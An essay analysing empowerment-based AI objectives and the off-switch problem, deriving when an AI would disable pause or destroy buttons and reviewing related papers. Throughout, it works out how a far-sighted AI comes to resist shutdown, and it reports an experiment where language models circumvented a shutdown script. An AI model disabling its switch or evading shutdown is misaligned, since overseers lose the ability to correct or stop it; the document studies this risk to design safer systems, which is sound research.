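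In the hardest task, the listener never used the waiting action without the extra reward. With the reward, one symbol came to mean "wait", and the speaker had nearly perfect control over the listener's movements. The average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.44, and the rate of hitting obstacles from 0.60 to 0.27. But in the simplest task, the pairs with the extra reward did worse, averaging 0.41 from the target instead of 0.22.

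Van der Heiden and colleagues speculate that the extra reward helped keep waiting available as a possible "stop" signal. The size of the vocabulary probably mattered too. With five symbols and five actions, the speaker has the most influence only if each symbol leads to a different action, so one symbol has to mean "wait". With fewer symbols or more actions, the speaker could have had the most influence possible without a symbol for waiting. Van der Heiden and colleagues note that their measure ignores whether the listener's reaction is a good one, and they rely on the task reward for that.

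Their version of transfer empowerment also differs from Salge and Polani's because it measures the speaker's influence on the listener's next action, so the influence has to pass through the listener's perception and decision. A robot that stops when it hears "stop" would add to this measure, but a button that cuts the power might add nothing because it bypasses the robot's decision.

To protect the person's power to stop the robot specifically, a designer could narrow the sensor in Salge and Polani's version to a single reading of whether the robot is running. Transfer empowerment would then be 1 bit while the button works and 0 once the robot has covered it. The person's ability to steer the robot would not add to this value, and the value would not shrink as the person came to depend more on the robot. How much this bit counts in the robot's decision would depend on the weight the designer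 gives the transfer term. The term would still favor keeping the switch available over a permanent shutdown, because after a permanent shutdown the person can no longer change the reading and transfer empowerment is 0.

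## When the switch's value outweighs the cost of shutdown

A working off-switch adds b bits to the human term in every time step that the AI runs. It also lets the person stop the AI, which would then have no empowerment of its own and give the person no help. An AI that maximises its total score therefore has to weigh the b bits per step against the score it would lose if the person stopped it.

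The simplified model below makes this comparison exact. It is meant for explanation, and nobody has proposed it as a design. The AI chooses one policy and keeps to it, either leaving the switch working or disabling it. Disabling the switch carries no penalty and always succeeds. As before, the person has y bits of power with the AI running and x with it off, and d is the gap between them. While it runs, the AI has e bits of empowerment of its own, which count with self-weight r. All these numbers stay constant over time.

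| State of the AI | Score per step |
|---|---|
| Running, switch disabled | y + r·e |
| Running, switch working | y + b + r·e |
| Paused | x + b |
| Shut down for good | x |

The person keeps the switch during a pause but not after a permanent shutdown.

The AI adds up the scores of all future steps, multiplying each by γ once for every step of delay. A constant score of s per step therefore totals s + γs + γ²s + … = s / (1 − γ).

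### The condition for permanent shutdown

If the AI disables the switch, it runs forever, and its total is

V_disable = (y + r·e) / (1 − γ).

If it leaves the switch working, it scores y + b + r·e now. At the next step, the person has shut it down for good with probability q. Otherwise, the AI is in the same position as before:

V_leave = y + b + r·e + γ × [(1 − q) × V_leave + q × x / (1 − γ)].

Moving the V_leave terms to one side gives

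V_leave × (1 − γ + γq) = y + b + r·e + [γq / (1 − γ)] × x.

Multiplying V_disable by the same factor gives

V_disable × (1 − γ + γq) = y + r·e + [γq / (1 − γ)] × (y + r·e).

The factor is positive, so leaving the switch working is better exactly when the first right-hand side is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other leaves

**b > [γq / (1 − γ)] × (d + r·e).**

The left side is what the switch adds in one step. The right side is what the AI risks by leaving the switch in place for that step, which is a chance q of losing d + r·e bits in every later step. This sum combines the person's loss and the AI's own loss, so the self-term increases the right side but is only part of it.

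### The condition for a pause

Suppose instead that the person can only pause the AI. It is running now, and at each later step the person has it paused with probability p, so p is also the share of the time that it spends paused. Leaving the switch working then has a total of

V_leave = y + b + r·e + [γ / (1 − γ)] × [(1 − p)(y + b + r·e) + p(x + b)]

= (y + b + r·e) / (1 − γ) − [γp / (1 − γ)] × (d + r·e).

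Subtracting V_disable and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the condition for leaving the switch working:

**b > γp × (d + r·e).**

When b is 1 and r is 0, this is the approximate condition that Heitzig and Potham derive for the pause button in their more elaborate model.

The factor 1 / (1 − γ) no longer appears. The AI and the person lose something only while a pause lasts, and the switch adds its b bits throughout, so a longer future increases both sides by the same proportion. The same holds when pauses come in long blocks, as long as the person eventually ends them. For an AI that barely discounts the future, the right side is then close to the share of time spent paused times d + r·e.

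### Worked numbers

Suppose a robot's off switch is worth one bit, the value of a free on/off choice. The person loses 3 bits of empowerment when the robot is off (d = 3). The robot's own empowerment is 5 bits (e = 5) with a self-weight of 0.2 (r = 0.2), which adds one bit to its score. So d + r·e is 4 bits per step, or 3 if r is 0. In one case, the person shuts the robot down permanently with a probability of 0.01 per step. In the other, the person keeps it paused a tenth of the time. The table gives the right-hand side of each condition, and the robot leaves the switch working only if that number is below 1.

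| Discount factor γ | Permanent, r = 0.2 | Permanent, r = 0 | Pause, r = 0.2 | Pause, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 2.97 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 | 39.96 | 29.97 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At γ = 0.9, the robot leaves the switch working in every column. At γ = 0.99, it accepts a switch that pauses it but disables one that ends it. Removing the self-term, by setting r to 0, lowers the figure for permanent shutdown from 3.96 to 2.97, which is nearly three times the switch's value. The robot starts disabling the switch that ends it at a γ of about 0.962 with the self-term and about 0.971 without it, so removing the term protects the switch only between those two values.

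These figures overstate the switch's value, because they count it as a full bit even though the person depends on the robot. If the person loses everything the robot helps with when it is off, a gap of 3 bits reduces b to only 0.17. The robot would then disable a permanent off-switch even at γ = 0.9, with or without the self-term.

The pause condition can also fail, but only if the person uses the switch a lot. At γ = 0.99, this robot would tolerate being paused up to about 25 per cent of the time, or 34 per cent if r were 0.

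### Why a longer horizon works against the switch

The factor γ / (1 − γ) is the average look-ahead in steps, so the condition for permanent shutdown becomes

b > (average look-ahead) × q × (d + r·e).

With q at 0.01, the robot expects to run for about 100 steps before the person shuts it down. It leaves the switch alone only if its average look-ahead is shorter than that time multiplied by b / (d + r·e). In the example, this fraction is 1/4 with the self-term, which gives a limit of 25 steps, and 1/3 without it, which gives a limit of about 33.

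Whether the robot disables the switch depends on how far it looks ahead compared with how long it expects to last. Rarer presses raise the safe limit on look-ahead but don't remove it. If the person shut the robot down once in 10,000 steps on average, the switch would be safe only up to a look-ahead of 2,500 steps. As long as q and d + r·e are both above zero, some γ below 1 is high enough for the robot to disable the switch.

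The person has the switch only while the robot exists, so the switch's total value cannot keep growing with the loss from shutdown. In the example, the switch yields about 100 bits before the expected shutdown, one for each step. The loss of 4 bits per step continues indefinitely after the shutdown, so the robot counts more of it the further ahead it looks.

Researchers have found a similar effect in agents whose objectives have no human term. According to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown in many situations, because for most reward functions some other state that the agent can stay in gives more reward than being off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses these results and a conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other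 agents' expense.

Krakovna and Kramár's version, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), starts from a reward function under which shutting down is best, and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the discount factor γ is above a threshold, shutting down is no longer best. Each such state yields another reward function that favors staying on, so with n of them, shutdown-avoiding goals make up at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the agent's training.

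*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that this treats all those goals as equally likely, as if training taught an agent nothing about unfamiliar situations. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to predictions about what a trained agent will want, but it doesn't apply to the robot in the example, because the designers wrote its objective.

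Making the switch harder to disable doesn't remove the effect of the horizon either. Suppose disabling it costs the robot C bits, once, at the start. The robot still does it whenever C is less than V_disable − V_leave, which works out as

{[γq / (1 − γ)] × (d + r·e) − b} / (1 − γ + γq).

In the example, this is about 149 bits at γ = 0.99 and about 3,500 at γ = 0.999. Without the self-term, the first figure is still 99 bits. The amount grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so a sufficiently patient robot would accept any fixed loss. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an AI that cares only about its own reward. Given any chance of shutdown above zero and any finite loss from confronting people, such an AI chooses confrontation if it is sufficiently far-sighted.

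### Self-preservation for the person's sake

Salge and Polani draw their conjecture that a robot would preserve itself for people's benefit from a thought experiment. A robot must either scratch one person or allow every robot on Earth to be destroyed. A strict reading of Asimov's laws requires it to avoid the scratch. Salge and Polani suspect that people might prefer to be scratched, because otherwise no robots would be left to carry out their commands or protect them, and building new ones would take a great deal of work.

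Over a long enough horizon, these losses show up in human empowerment itself. Salge and Polani therefore conjecture that a robot that maximised only human empowerment would look after itself and respond reliably to people, if it looked far enough ahead. The terms for the robot's own empowerment and for transfer empowerment would then be short-term stand-ins for this longer calculation, which might also supply a natural trade-off between them, instead of weights that someone has to choose. Heitzig and Potham likewise expect, without a formal analysis, that an AI guided only by human power would protect its own existence.

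The r = 0 columns of the table show the same effect, even though the robot in them has no interest in its own survival. The 2.97 at γ = 0.99 comes entirely from the help that the person would lose. That loss is a good reason for the robot to avoid falling down the stairs, but it is just as large when the person presses the off-switch, and b is the only part of the human term that represents the press as a decision the robot should respect.

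Salge and Polani's horizon, however, is the number of steps in a single calculation of empowerment, not a discount factor. Pressing the switch is one of the person's possible actions in that calculation, and adding a possible action never lowers channel capacity. The person's empowerment is therefore at least as high with the switch as without it, however many steps the calculation covers.

The loss enters when the robot compares the expected empowerment of its actions, which includes the chance that it will be off at the next step. Leaving the switch working is then better when

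(1 − q)(y + b + r·e) + q·x > y + r·e, or b > [q / (1 − q)] × (d + r·e).

In the example, the right side is 0.04, far below the switch's value of one bit. The factor 1 / (1 − γ) does not appear because the robot evaluates only one next state and doesn't add up the steps after it.

Extending this kind of horizon can still weaken the switch indirectly. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that short-term empowerment generally leads to different actions than long-term empowerment. A household robot may hardly affect where a person can get to over three steps, but over a whole day it may increase the number of outcomes they can reach from a few to hundreds. The gap d then grows with the horizon, and b shrinks if turning the robot off rules out those outcomes. With r at 0 and q at 0.01, the robot leaves the switch working at a gap of 3 bits, where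 b is 0.17 and the right side is 0.03. At 5 bits, b is 0.044 and the right side is 0.051, so the robot disables the switch.

Whether the conjecture is bad news for the off-switch therefore depends on how designers lengthen the horizon. If the robot adds up human empowerment over many future steps, the threat to a permanent off-switch grows in proportion to the number of steps. If it instead makes one longer calculation for the next state only, the threat grows only as fast as the person's dependence.

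### When another AI takes over

The permanent-shutdown condition assumes that the person goes without help forever. In practice, they might install another robot. Suppose a replacement arrives after the person has spent k steps without one, and gives them the same y bits of power as before. The human term then loses d bits for k steps, but the self-term still loses r·e bits in every later step, since it counts only what this particular robot can do. The condition for leaving the switch working becomes

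b > [γq / (1 − γ)] × [d × (1 − γ^k) + r·e].

This leaves out any off-switch on the replacement, which would be a further reason to accept shutdown. For the same robot at γ = 0.99, the right side is:

| Steps without a robot | r = 0.2 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 1.17 |
| No replacement | 3.96 | 2.97 |

Without a self-term, the robot leaves the switch working if the replacement arrives within 40 steps, but with one, it disables the switch even when the person would wait only one step. The human term can lose at most about q × d × k bits, or 0.3 bits for a ten-step wait, however far ahead the robot looks, while the self-term's loss keeps growing as the robot looks further ahead. Removing the self-term therefore determines whether the robot leaves the switch working when a replacement arrives soon, although it made little difference when shutdown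 left the person permanently without help.

A replacement may even make things worse if the AI cares about its own survival. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that knowing a new version will replace it could give such an AI an urgent reason to act against people, even if it is not certain that its plan will work.

Some experiments suggest that language models can behave more like the robot without a self-term. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. In a follow-up with three leading models, the resistance disappeared when Google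 DeepMind's interpretability team explained that the models were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

An AI that valued its own empowerment would have had at least as much reason to resist after hearing this. The result is consistent with the models protecting the task, since a better system could finish it. But it comes from a single kind of task with nothing important at stake, and the models' designers had not deliberately made them value their own empowerment.

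The human term counts replacement only if it is realistic. Salge and Polani doubt that people could restore all the world's robots quickly, or perhaps at all. The robot also relies on its own estimate of k, and a robot that estimates that it is hard to replace has more reason to disable the switch.

### The case against simply shortening the horizon

If a long look-ahead causes the failure, designers could give the AI a short one. In the example, any γ below 0.96 protects the switch. But that limit depends on the other numbers, most of all on q, and the figure of 0.01 for q is an average over ordinary days. Once the robot sees the person reaching for the switch, it may put the chance of a press at 0.5 per step. If it treats that chance as lasting, the right side at γ = 0.9 is 9 × 0.5 × 4 = 18 bits, far more than the switch is worth. Even with an average look-ahead of a single step, the right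 side is 2 bits, still more than the switch is worth. So a short look-ahead, like a fixed number of steps, still leaves the robot a reason to get in the way at the last moment.

A short horizon also makes an AI less useful. Thornley, in *The shutdown problem* (2024), calls an agent minimally patient if it accepts less now in return for more later in at least one case. He proves that, under some standard assumptions about its preferences, any such agent will in some cases give something up to prevent or cause a later press of its shutdown button. A more patient agent will give up more.

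Thornley gives the example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, it would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. An agent without even this much patience would seem to be "flailing wildly", he writes, because it would never do anything whose benefits came more than a step later. He considers training impatient agents a promising idea, but concludes that every degree of impatience means giving up either usefulness or control over the off-switch. The approach works only if people can ensure that tampering requires the agent to sacrifice more than it is willing to.

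Another approach is to make an AI indifferent to how long it runs, but this has a similar drawback. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button gave them extra time. The agents collected as many coins as they could in whatever time they had, but were as likely to skip the extra time as to take it. They therefore missed coins that ordinary agents would have collected. Placing more coins within reach of the longer run can make this loss arbitrarily large.

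Engineers use short horizons for other safety purposes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "myopic" training, which updates an AI based only on outcomes within a limited time. According to the paper, a naive version might produce agents incapable of long-term planning, which would rule out many of the uses people want. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) combines a short training horizon with approval from an overseer who considers the long term. Because the overseer supplies some of the planning, the AI can act sensibly over long periods without optimising for distant outcomes itself.

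Farquhar and colleagues describe the horizon as a dial for trading performance against safety, but add that it comes with no guarantees. An agent that looks a little further ahead can do worse overall than one that looks less far, and a short-sighted agent can stumble on a strategy that works in the long run. They think it very unlikely that such an agent would find a harmful long-term strategy without planning for it. In the kitchen, though, the robot could cover the button without any long-term plan. The spot that covers the button may be slightly better for the cupboard over the next ten seconds, and a robot that doesn't look far enough ahead to see the button's value would put the cupboard there.

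Shortening the robot's horizon to protect the switch would also work against Salge and Polani's reasons for including a self-term. They see it as a stand-in for benefits to people that a short calculation misses. With a shorter horizon, the robot might neglect its own upkeep, and its designer might add a larger self-term to compensate. That would raise r and therefore the right side of both conditions.

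### When the AI is doing harm

The person's power can also be higher with the AI off. The gap d is then negative, and a longer horizon favors the switch. For the robot that keeps the person in one room when they could otherwise reach eight, d is −3 and b is about 3.2 bits. If the self-term adds one bit as before, d + r·e is −2, so the right side of the permanent-shutdown condition is negative at every γ. The robot leaves the switch working, and it gains more from being shut down the further it looks ahead.

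A large enough weight r on the robot's own empowerment can undo this. If r were above 0.6, the robot's 5 bits of empowerment would count for more than the person's loss of 3. At r = 1, d + r·e is 2 bits. The robot would still leave the switch working at γ = 0.99, where the right side is 1.98. At γ = 0.999, the right side is nearly 20, and the robot would disable the switch to keep confining the person.

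The difficulty with a small self-weight is that the robot has to know it is doing harm. A robot that knew this would have good reason to stop without anyone pressing a switch. People need the switch most when the robot's estimate of d is positive but wrong.

A request to stop can correct that estimate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that when people try to shut an AI down, this is credible evidence that something bad may happen if it continues. An AI that had expected to do good by staying on might then come to prefer being off. Suppose the person has 10 bits of power with the robot's help, 7 bits without it, and none if the robot is about to do serious damage. The gap is 3 in the good case and −7 in the bad one. If the robot puts the probability of the bad case at h after hearing the request, the expected gap is

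3 × (1 − h) − 7 × h = 3 − 10h.

This is negative once h is above 0.3. The threshold rises to 0.4 when the self-term adds one bit, and to 0.8 with equal weights, where the self-term adds 5 bits. With the self-term, the robot therefore needs more evidence before it accepts shutdown at any horizon.

How much h rises depends on whether the robot thinks the person knows something it doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI and a rational human who want the same outcome but see different parts of the situation. In some cases, the AI still does best by avoiding shutdown. Giving either side more information doesn't reliably help, and can make the AI defer to the human less often. In the kitchen, a robot with a sensor in the pipes may discount a person's worry about a leak that it has ruled out. It would usually be right to do so, but it would also discount the worry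 if the sensor were broken.

A request to stop is also weaker evidence for an AI that values empowerment than for one that tries to satisfy people's preferences. The request shows something about what the person wants, but the human term counts only what they are able to do. A person may want the robot off because it is noisy or because they don't like being watched while they cook. Neither reason implies that they have fewer options while it runs, so the robot could understand the request perfectly and still estimate the gap at 3 bits.

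## Pause and destroy buttons when the AI values only human power

An AI with a self-weight of 0 values only human power. Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do if people had one button to pause it and another to destroy it, and it could disable either one. They conclude that it would usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

Their human term measures how many goals people could attain, rather than channel capacity. How it adds up power across people and over time matters a great deal for the pause button.

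### Counting attainable goals

Channel capacity counts every distinguishable outcome, whether or not anyone could want it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, give an example of the problem. A person has one of four goals and three steps to act, and a robot chooses what the person can control. It can give them a board of seven toggles that don't affect any of the goals. The person can flip one toggle or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Or the robot can let the person achieve whichever goal they have, which allows only 13 histories (four goals at three possible times, plus one in which nothing happens), or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the toggles and leave all four goals out of reach.

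Heitzig and Potham start from the goals instead. For each goal on a list, their robot estimates how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. This number, the capability C, is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is

C = γ_h × (expected capability at the next step),

and it is 0 once the world has reached an end state in which the goal does not hold. The person's discount factor, γ_h, makes slow successes count for less. With γ_h at 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81. If they have an even chance of reaching it at the next step and no chance afterwards, the capability is 0.45.

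The robot does not try to find out which goal the person actually has. It does need a model of what the person would do in pursuit of each one, including their habits, their mistakes and the social norms they follow. The capabilities then combine into the person's power in bits:

I = log₂ (sum over all goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. It makes a few reliable options worth more than many unreliable ones. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

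A measure based on success also detects buttons that do the wrong thing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare an interface that delivers the intended one of two goals 90 per cent of the time with a rewired one that delivers the other goal instead. An observer who saw the outcome would learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal in either case, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90 per cent to zero. If a robot's stop button started it and its start button stopped it, the pair would carry as much information as correctly labelled buttons, and only a measure based on success would detect the fault.

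Heitzig and Potham's formula also accounts for human error, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose someone picks the right one of two options 88 per cent of the time and makes more mistakes as options are added. With ζ at 2, that person's power is greatest with about six options. Adding a thirteenth button to a panel of twelve would lower it by about 0.04 bits, whereas an extra option never lowers channel capacity. The switch value b could therefore be negative on a panel with many buttons. Their analysis of the two buttons omits this effect and treats each working button as worth a full bit.

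### Adding up power over people and time

Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power at a given moment into a single number,

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξI)),

where ξ (xi) sets the robot's aversion to inequality. If two people have one bit each and ξ is 1, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and P is 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. More generally, the loss of one person's last bit outweighs any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who started with one bit each. That is one other person at ξ = 1 and seven at ξ = 3.

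To compare futures, the robot converts P into a loss at each step, 2^(−ηP), and adds up the losses, discounting by γ for every step of delay. The parameter η (eta) sets its aversion to uneven power over time. With only one person, P equals ξI, so the loss per step is

2^(−kI), where k = ξ × η.

At k = 1, each extra bit halves the loss. Without discounting, two steps with one bit each give a total loss of ½ + ½ = 1. Two bits at one step and none at the other give ¼ + 1 = 1.25, so the robot prefers the even spread. This preference fades as k approaches 0, and the robot then just adds up bits, as in the simple model used earlier for pauses and permanent shutdown.

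Another parameter controls how averse the robot is to uncertainty. For the two buttons, Heitzig and Potham set it so that the robot just minimises its expected total loss.

### Two buttons and six states

As before, the person has y bits of power from their ordinary goals while the robot runs and x bits while it does not. Each working button adds one bit. The state determines what the person and the robot can do with the buttons.

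| State | Person's power (bits) | What the person can do with the buttons | What the robot can do with the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, neither works | y | Nothing | Enable pause, or both |
| Running, only pause works | y + 1 | Pause the robot | Disable pause, or enable destroy |
| Running, both work | y + 2 | Pause or destroy the robot | Disable destroy, or both |
| Paused, only pause works | x + 1 | Let the robot resume | Nothing |
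| Paused, both work | x + 2 | Let the robot resume, or destroy it | Nothing |
| Destroyed | x | Nothing | Nothing |

The robot can change the buttons only at steps when the person has not just pressed one. It expects the person to have it paused with probability p at each later step if the pause button works, and to destroy it with probability q if the destroy button works. These probabilities do not affect the bits in the table, which count what the person could do.

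Since p, q and the person's power do not change over time, the robot has reason to keep doing whatever it does once. It therefore compares three policies: disabling both buttons, keeping only the pause button, or keeping both. According to Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, the robot disables the destroy button for most parameter values. It keeps the pause button unless p, q or the gap d is too large.

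When x and y are both large, the robot keeps the pause button if γpd is below about 1, as in the simple model. It keeps the destroy button as well only if

γq × [1 + d × (1 − γp)] < 1 − γ.

The square brackets contain what the person loses at each step after the robot's destruction. They lose the pause button, which was worth one bit, and they lose the robot's help for the share of time when it would have been running. If the gap is 10 bits and p is 0.05, this comes to about 10.5 bits per step. The destroy button then survives only below the following values of q:

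| γ | Average look-ahead (steps) | Highest q at which the destroy button survives | Average wait before a press at that q (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.011 | 95 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.00096 | 1,040 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.000095 | 10,490 |

In each row, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if it expects to last about ten and a half times as long as it looks ahead. A patient robot with a useful job will rarely expect to last that long, so it will usually disable the button even though it does not value its own survival.

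Heitzig and Potham ran a simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, varying p and q. When p was below about 1/11, the robot kept the pause button and disabled the destroy button, unless q was negligible. It kept both buttons only where it expected hardly anyone to press destroy. If the person keeps the robot paused almost all the time, the robot disables both buttons, unless its help is worth less than the one bit that the pause button adds.

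### A mismatch in the proof

One step in the proof of Proposition 10 does not match the rest of the paper. In the paper's formula for long-term power, a person with y bits contributes a loss of 2^(−ky), but the proof uses y^(−k). At k = 1, a fall from 100 bits to 90 raises y^(−k) by 11 per cent, from 0.0100 to 0.0111, but multiplies 2^(−ky) by 1,024.

The expression in the proof would be correct if y were the number of goals the person could attain, not its logarithm. An earlier analysis of the buttons, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), counted y this way, so the expression probably carried over when they switched to bits. In that version, each button adds one goal instead of doubling the number of outcomes. For a person who can attain 100 goals with the robot's help, at γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, the robot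 keeps the destroy button only if the person could still attain about 92 goals without the robot.

Recomputing the pause condition with the loss in bits takes only a few lines. Multiplying all the losses by 2^(ky) leaves the comparison unchanged and makes the loss 1 per step when neither button works. With a working pause button, the loss is 2^(−k) per step while the robot runs and 2^(k(d−1)) while it is paused. After discounting, these two losses have weights of 1 − γp and γp, so the robot keeps the pause button if

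(1 − γp) × 2^(−k) + γp × 2^(k(d−1)) < 1.

Multiplying by 2^k and rearranging gives, for any positive gap,

**γp < (2^k − 1) / (2^(kd) − 1).**

As k approaches 0, the right side approaches 1/d, which is Heitzig and Potham's approximation. For larger k, it falls quickly as the gap grows. The table gives the highest γp at which the pause button survives, where γp is roughly the share of time the person keeps the robot paused.

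| Dependence gap d (bits) | k near 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.089 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The bottom right entry corresponds to the simulation's gap of 10 bits. The button lowers the loss from 1 to ½ at each running step but raises it from 1 to 512 at each paused step, so it takes 1,022 running steps to make up for one paused step. A robot that operates 24 hours a day would disable its pause button if it expected the person to pause it for more than about a minute and a half a day. With the expression in the proof, the threshold would be a little over two hours a day.

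In the recomputation, the robot still tolerates far more pausing than destruction, but when people rely on it heavily, both limits are much lower than under the published approximation. With k = 1, a gap of 10 bits, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0005, the destroy button survives only up to a q of about 0.000004, compared with 0.0009 under the approximation. At p = 0.05, the pause button survives only if the gap is below about 4.4 bits, compared with about 20 under the approximation.

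The person's initial power also no longer matters. Under the expression in the proof, a loss of 10 bits counts for much less if the person starts with 100 bits than if they start with 20. When the loss is measured in bits, the two cases are the same, because the condition depends only on the gap. The length of the horizon still makes little difference to pauses.

Designers could protect the pause button by choosing a small k. For one person, only the product of ξ and η matters, so they could leave ξ at 1 and lower η to 0.1. Keeping ξ at 1 still prevents each person's last choice from being traded for gains to one other person. With a gap of 10 bits, the person could then keep the robot paused about 7 per cent of the time. But the robot would do less to even out people's power over time, including in situations unrelated to its buttons.

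Pursuing other aims tends to increase k. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to 1,000 others requires a ξ of about 10, so keeping k at 0.1 would require an η of 0.01. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper also requires η to be above 1, but the later paper drops this restriction. In an experiment, they used a ξ of 1 and an η of 1.1, which would lower the limit for a gap of 10 bits to about 0.0006.

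### Refusals that raise measured power

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when refusing increased human power as they measure it. Some refusals would be welcome. For example, a robot steadying a ladder should arguably ignore a pause button until the person has climbed down.

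How well this defence works depends on the measure and on the robot's estimates. Suppose the robot's help is worth 2 bits but it estimates 5, and the person keeps it paused a tenth of the time. With k at 1, the correct limit on pausing is about 33 per cent, but the robot uses about 3 per cent, so it disables a button it would have kept with the right estimate. Under the 1/d approximation, the two limits would have been 50 and 20 per cent, and the robot would have kept the button despite its error. For large gaps at k = 1, each bit by which the robot overestimates its help halves the pausing it accepts.

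The choice of goals is another weak point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that goal-based power is a safe objective by itself, and they warn that a robot maximising it can game the choice of goals. For instance, a list made up mostly of goals that need the robot would increase the measured gap and so strengthen the case for disabling the buttons. Their guarantees also apply to the real person only as far as the robot's model of that person is accurate.

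Switching to a different measure of power does not resolve the issue either, because the measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states in each environment twice, once by the person's empowerment and once by a bound derived from goal-based power. They left out irrelevant toggles and rewired interfaces, the two faults in their earlier examples. The average agreement between the rankings was still only 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An AI that protects a person's options by one measure may therefore reduce them by another.

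Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. Partly for this reason, they have the robot maximise it "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. A parameter, β, sets how strongly the robot favours better actions. Proposition 10 assumes an unlimited β, so a robot with a finite β might sometimes keep a button that it would disable under the proposition.

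In practice, softness may not help much. With k = 1, a gap of 10 bits, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, keeping the pause button makes the robot's total loss about 26 times as large. If the robot had β = 5 and chose once and for all between keeping and disabling the button, the odds against keeping it would be more than ten million to one. With a gap of only 2 bits, the odds would be about 16 to one in favor of keeping it. Softness matters mainly when the options are nearly equal, and the loss in bits makes that less common. Using the proof's expression, with x = 90 and y = 100, the same robot would choose almost at random, with odds of 1.02 to one in favor of keeping the button.

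Some researchers see measures of power mainly as a way to monitor AI systems. The LessWrong post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests trying formal measures of empowerment to detect whether people are losing power, but cautions that they may not be suitable as an objective for an AI.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that researchers could compute from records of how people use a system. It compares how often people achieve their goals with how often they would achieve them by chance. They advise against training on the statistic, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable. Applied to an off-switch, the statistic would show whether people who try to stop an AI succeed, if the records show what those people were trying to do.

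### What experiments have tested

A proof and a numerical simulation of the formulas support Proposition 10, but neither involves a robot that learns. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical validation to a companion paper and call for independent attempts to find the approach's flaws.

Their 2025 paper does include an experiment with a learning robot. In a small grid world, a simulated person wants to reach a green square but cannot open the locked door in the way. The robot has no information about which square the person wants, and counts every open square as a possible goal. In training, the program first learned how the person would try to reach each square. It then held that model fixed while the robot learned by trial and error which actions increased the person's long-term power.

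Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting conditions. They set ζ to 2, β to 5 and both discount factors to 0.99. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the person's way. Heitzig and Potham attribute this to the large increase in the person's power when a new area comes within reach.

The robot had become useful without guessing the person's goal, but the experiment provides little evidence about shutdown. Nobody could pause or destroy the robot, and it had no button to disable. Even with a pause button, the robot would have had little reason to disable it once the door was open, because the person no longer needed the robot and the gap would have been zero. A more demanding test would use a door that the robot has to hold open, so that the person loses access to part of the grid whenever they pause the robot.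 Researchers could then vary the size of that part and measure how much pausing the robot accepts before it disables the button. A gap of a few bits would be enough to distinguish the 1/d approximation from the recomputed condition.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends empowerment to language-model assistants that complete people's text or code. Its method, Empower, trains the assistant on text that people have already written, without trying to infer their goals. A language model estimates how likely each continuation is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest one whose likelihood stays above a threshold. Predictable text involves little choice, so the assistant writes the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the person.

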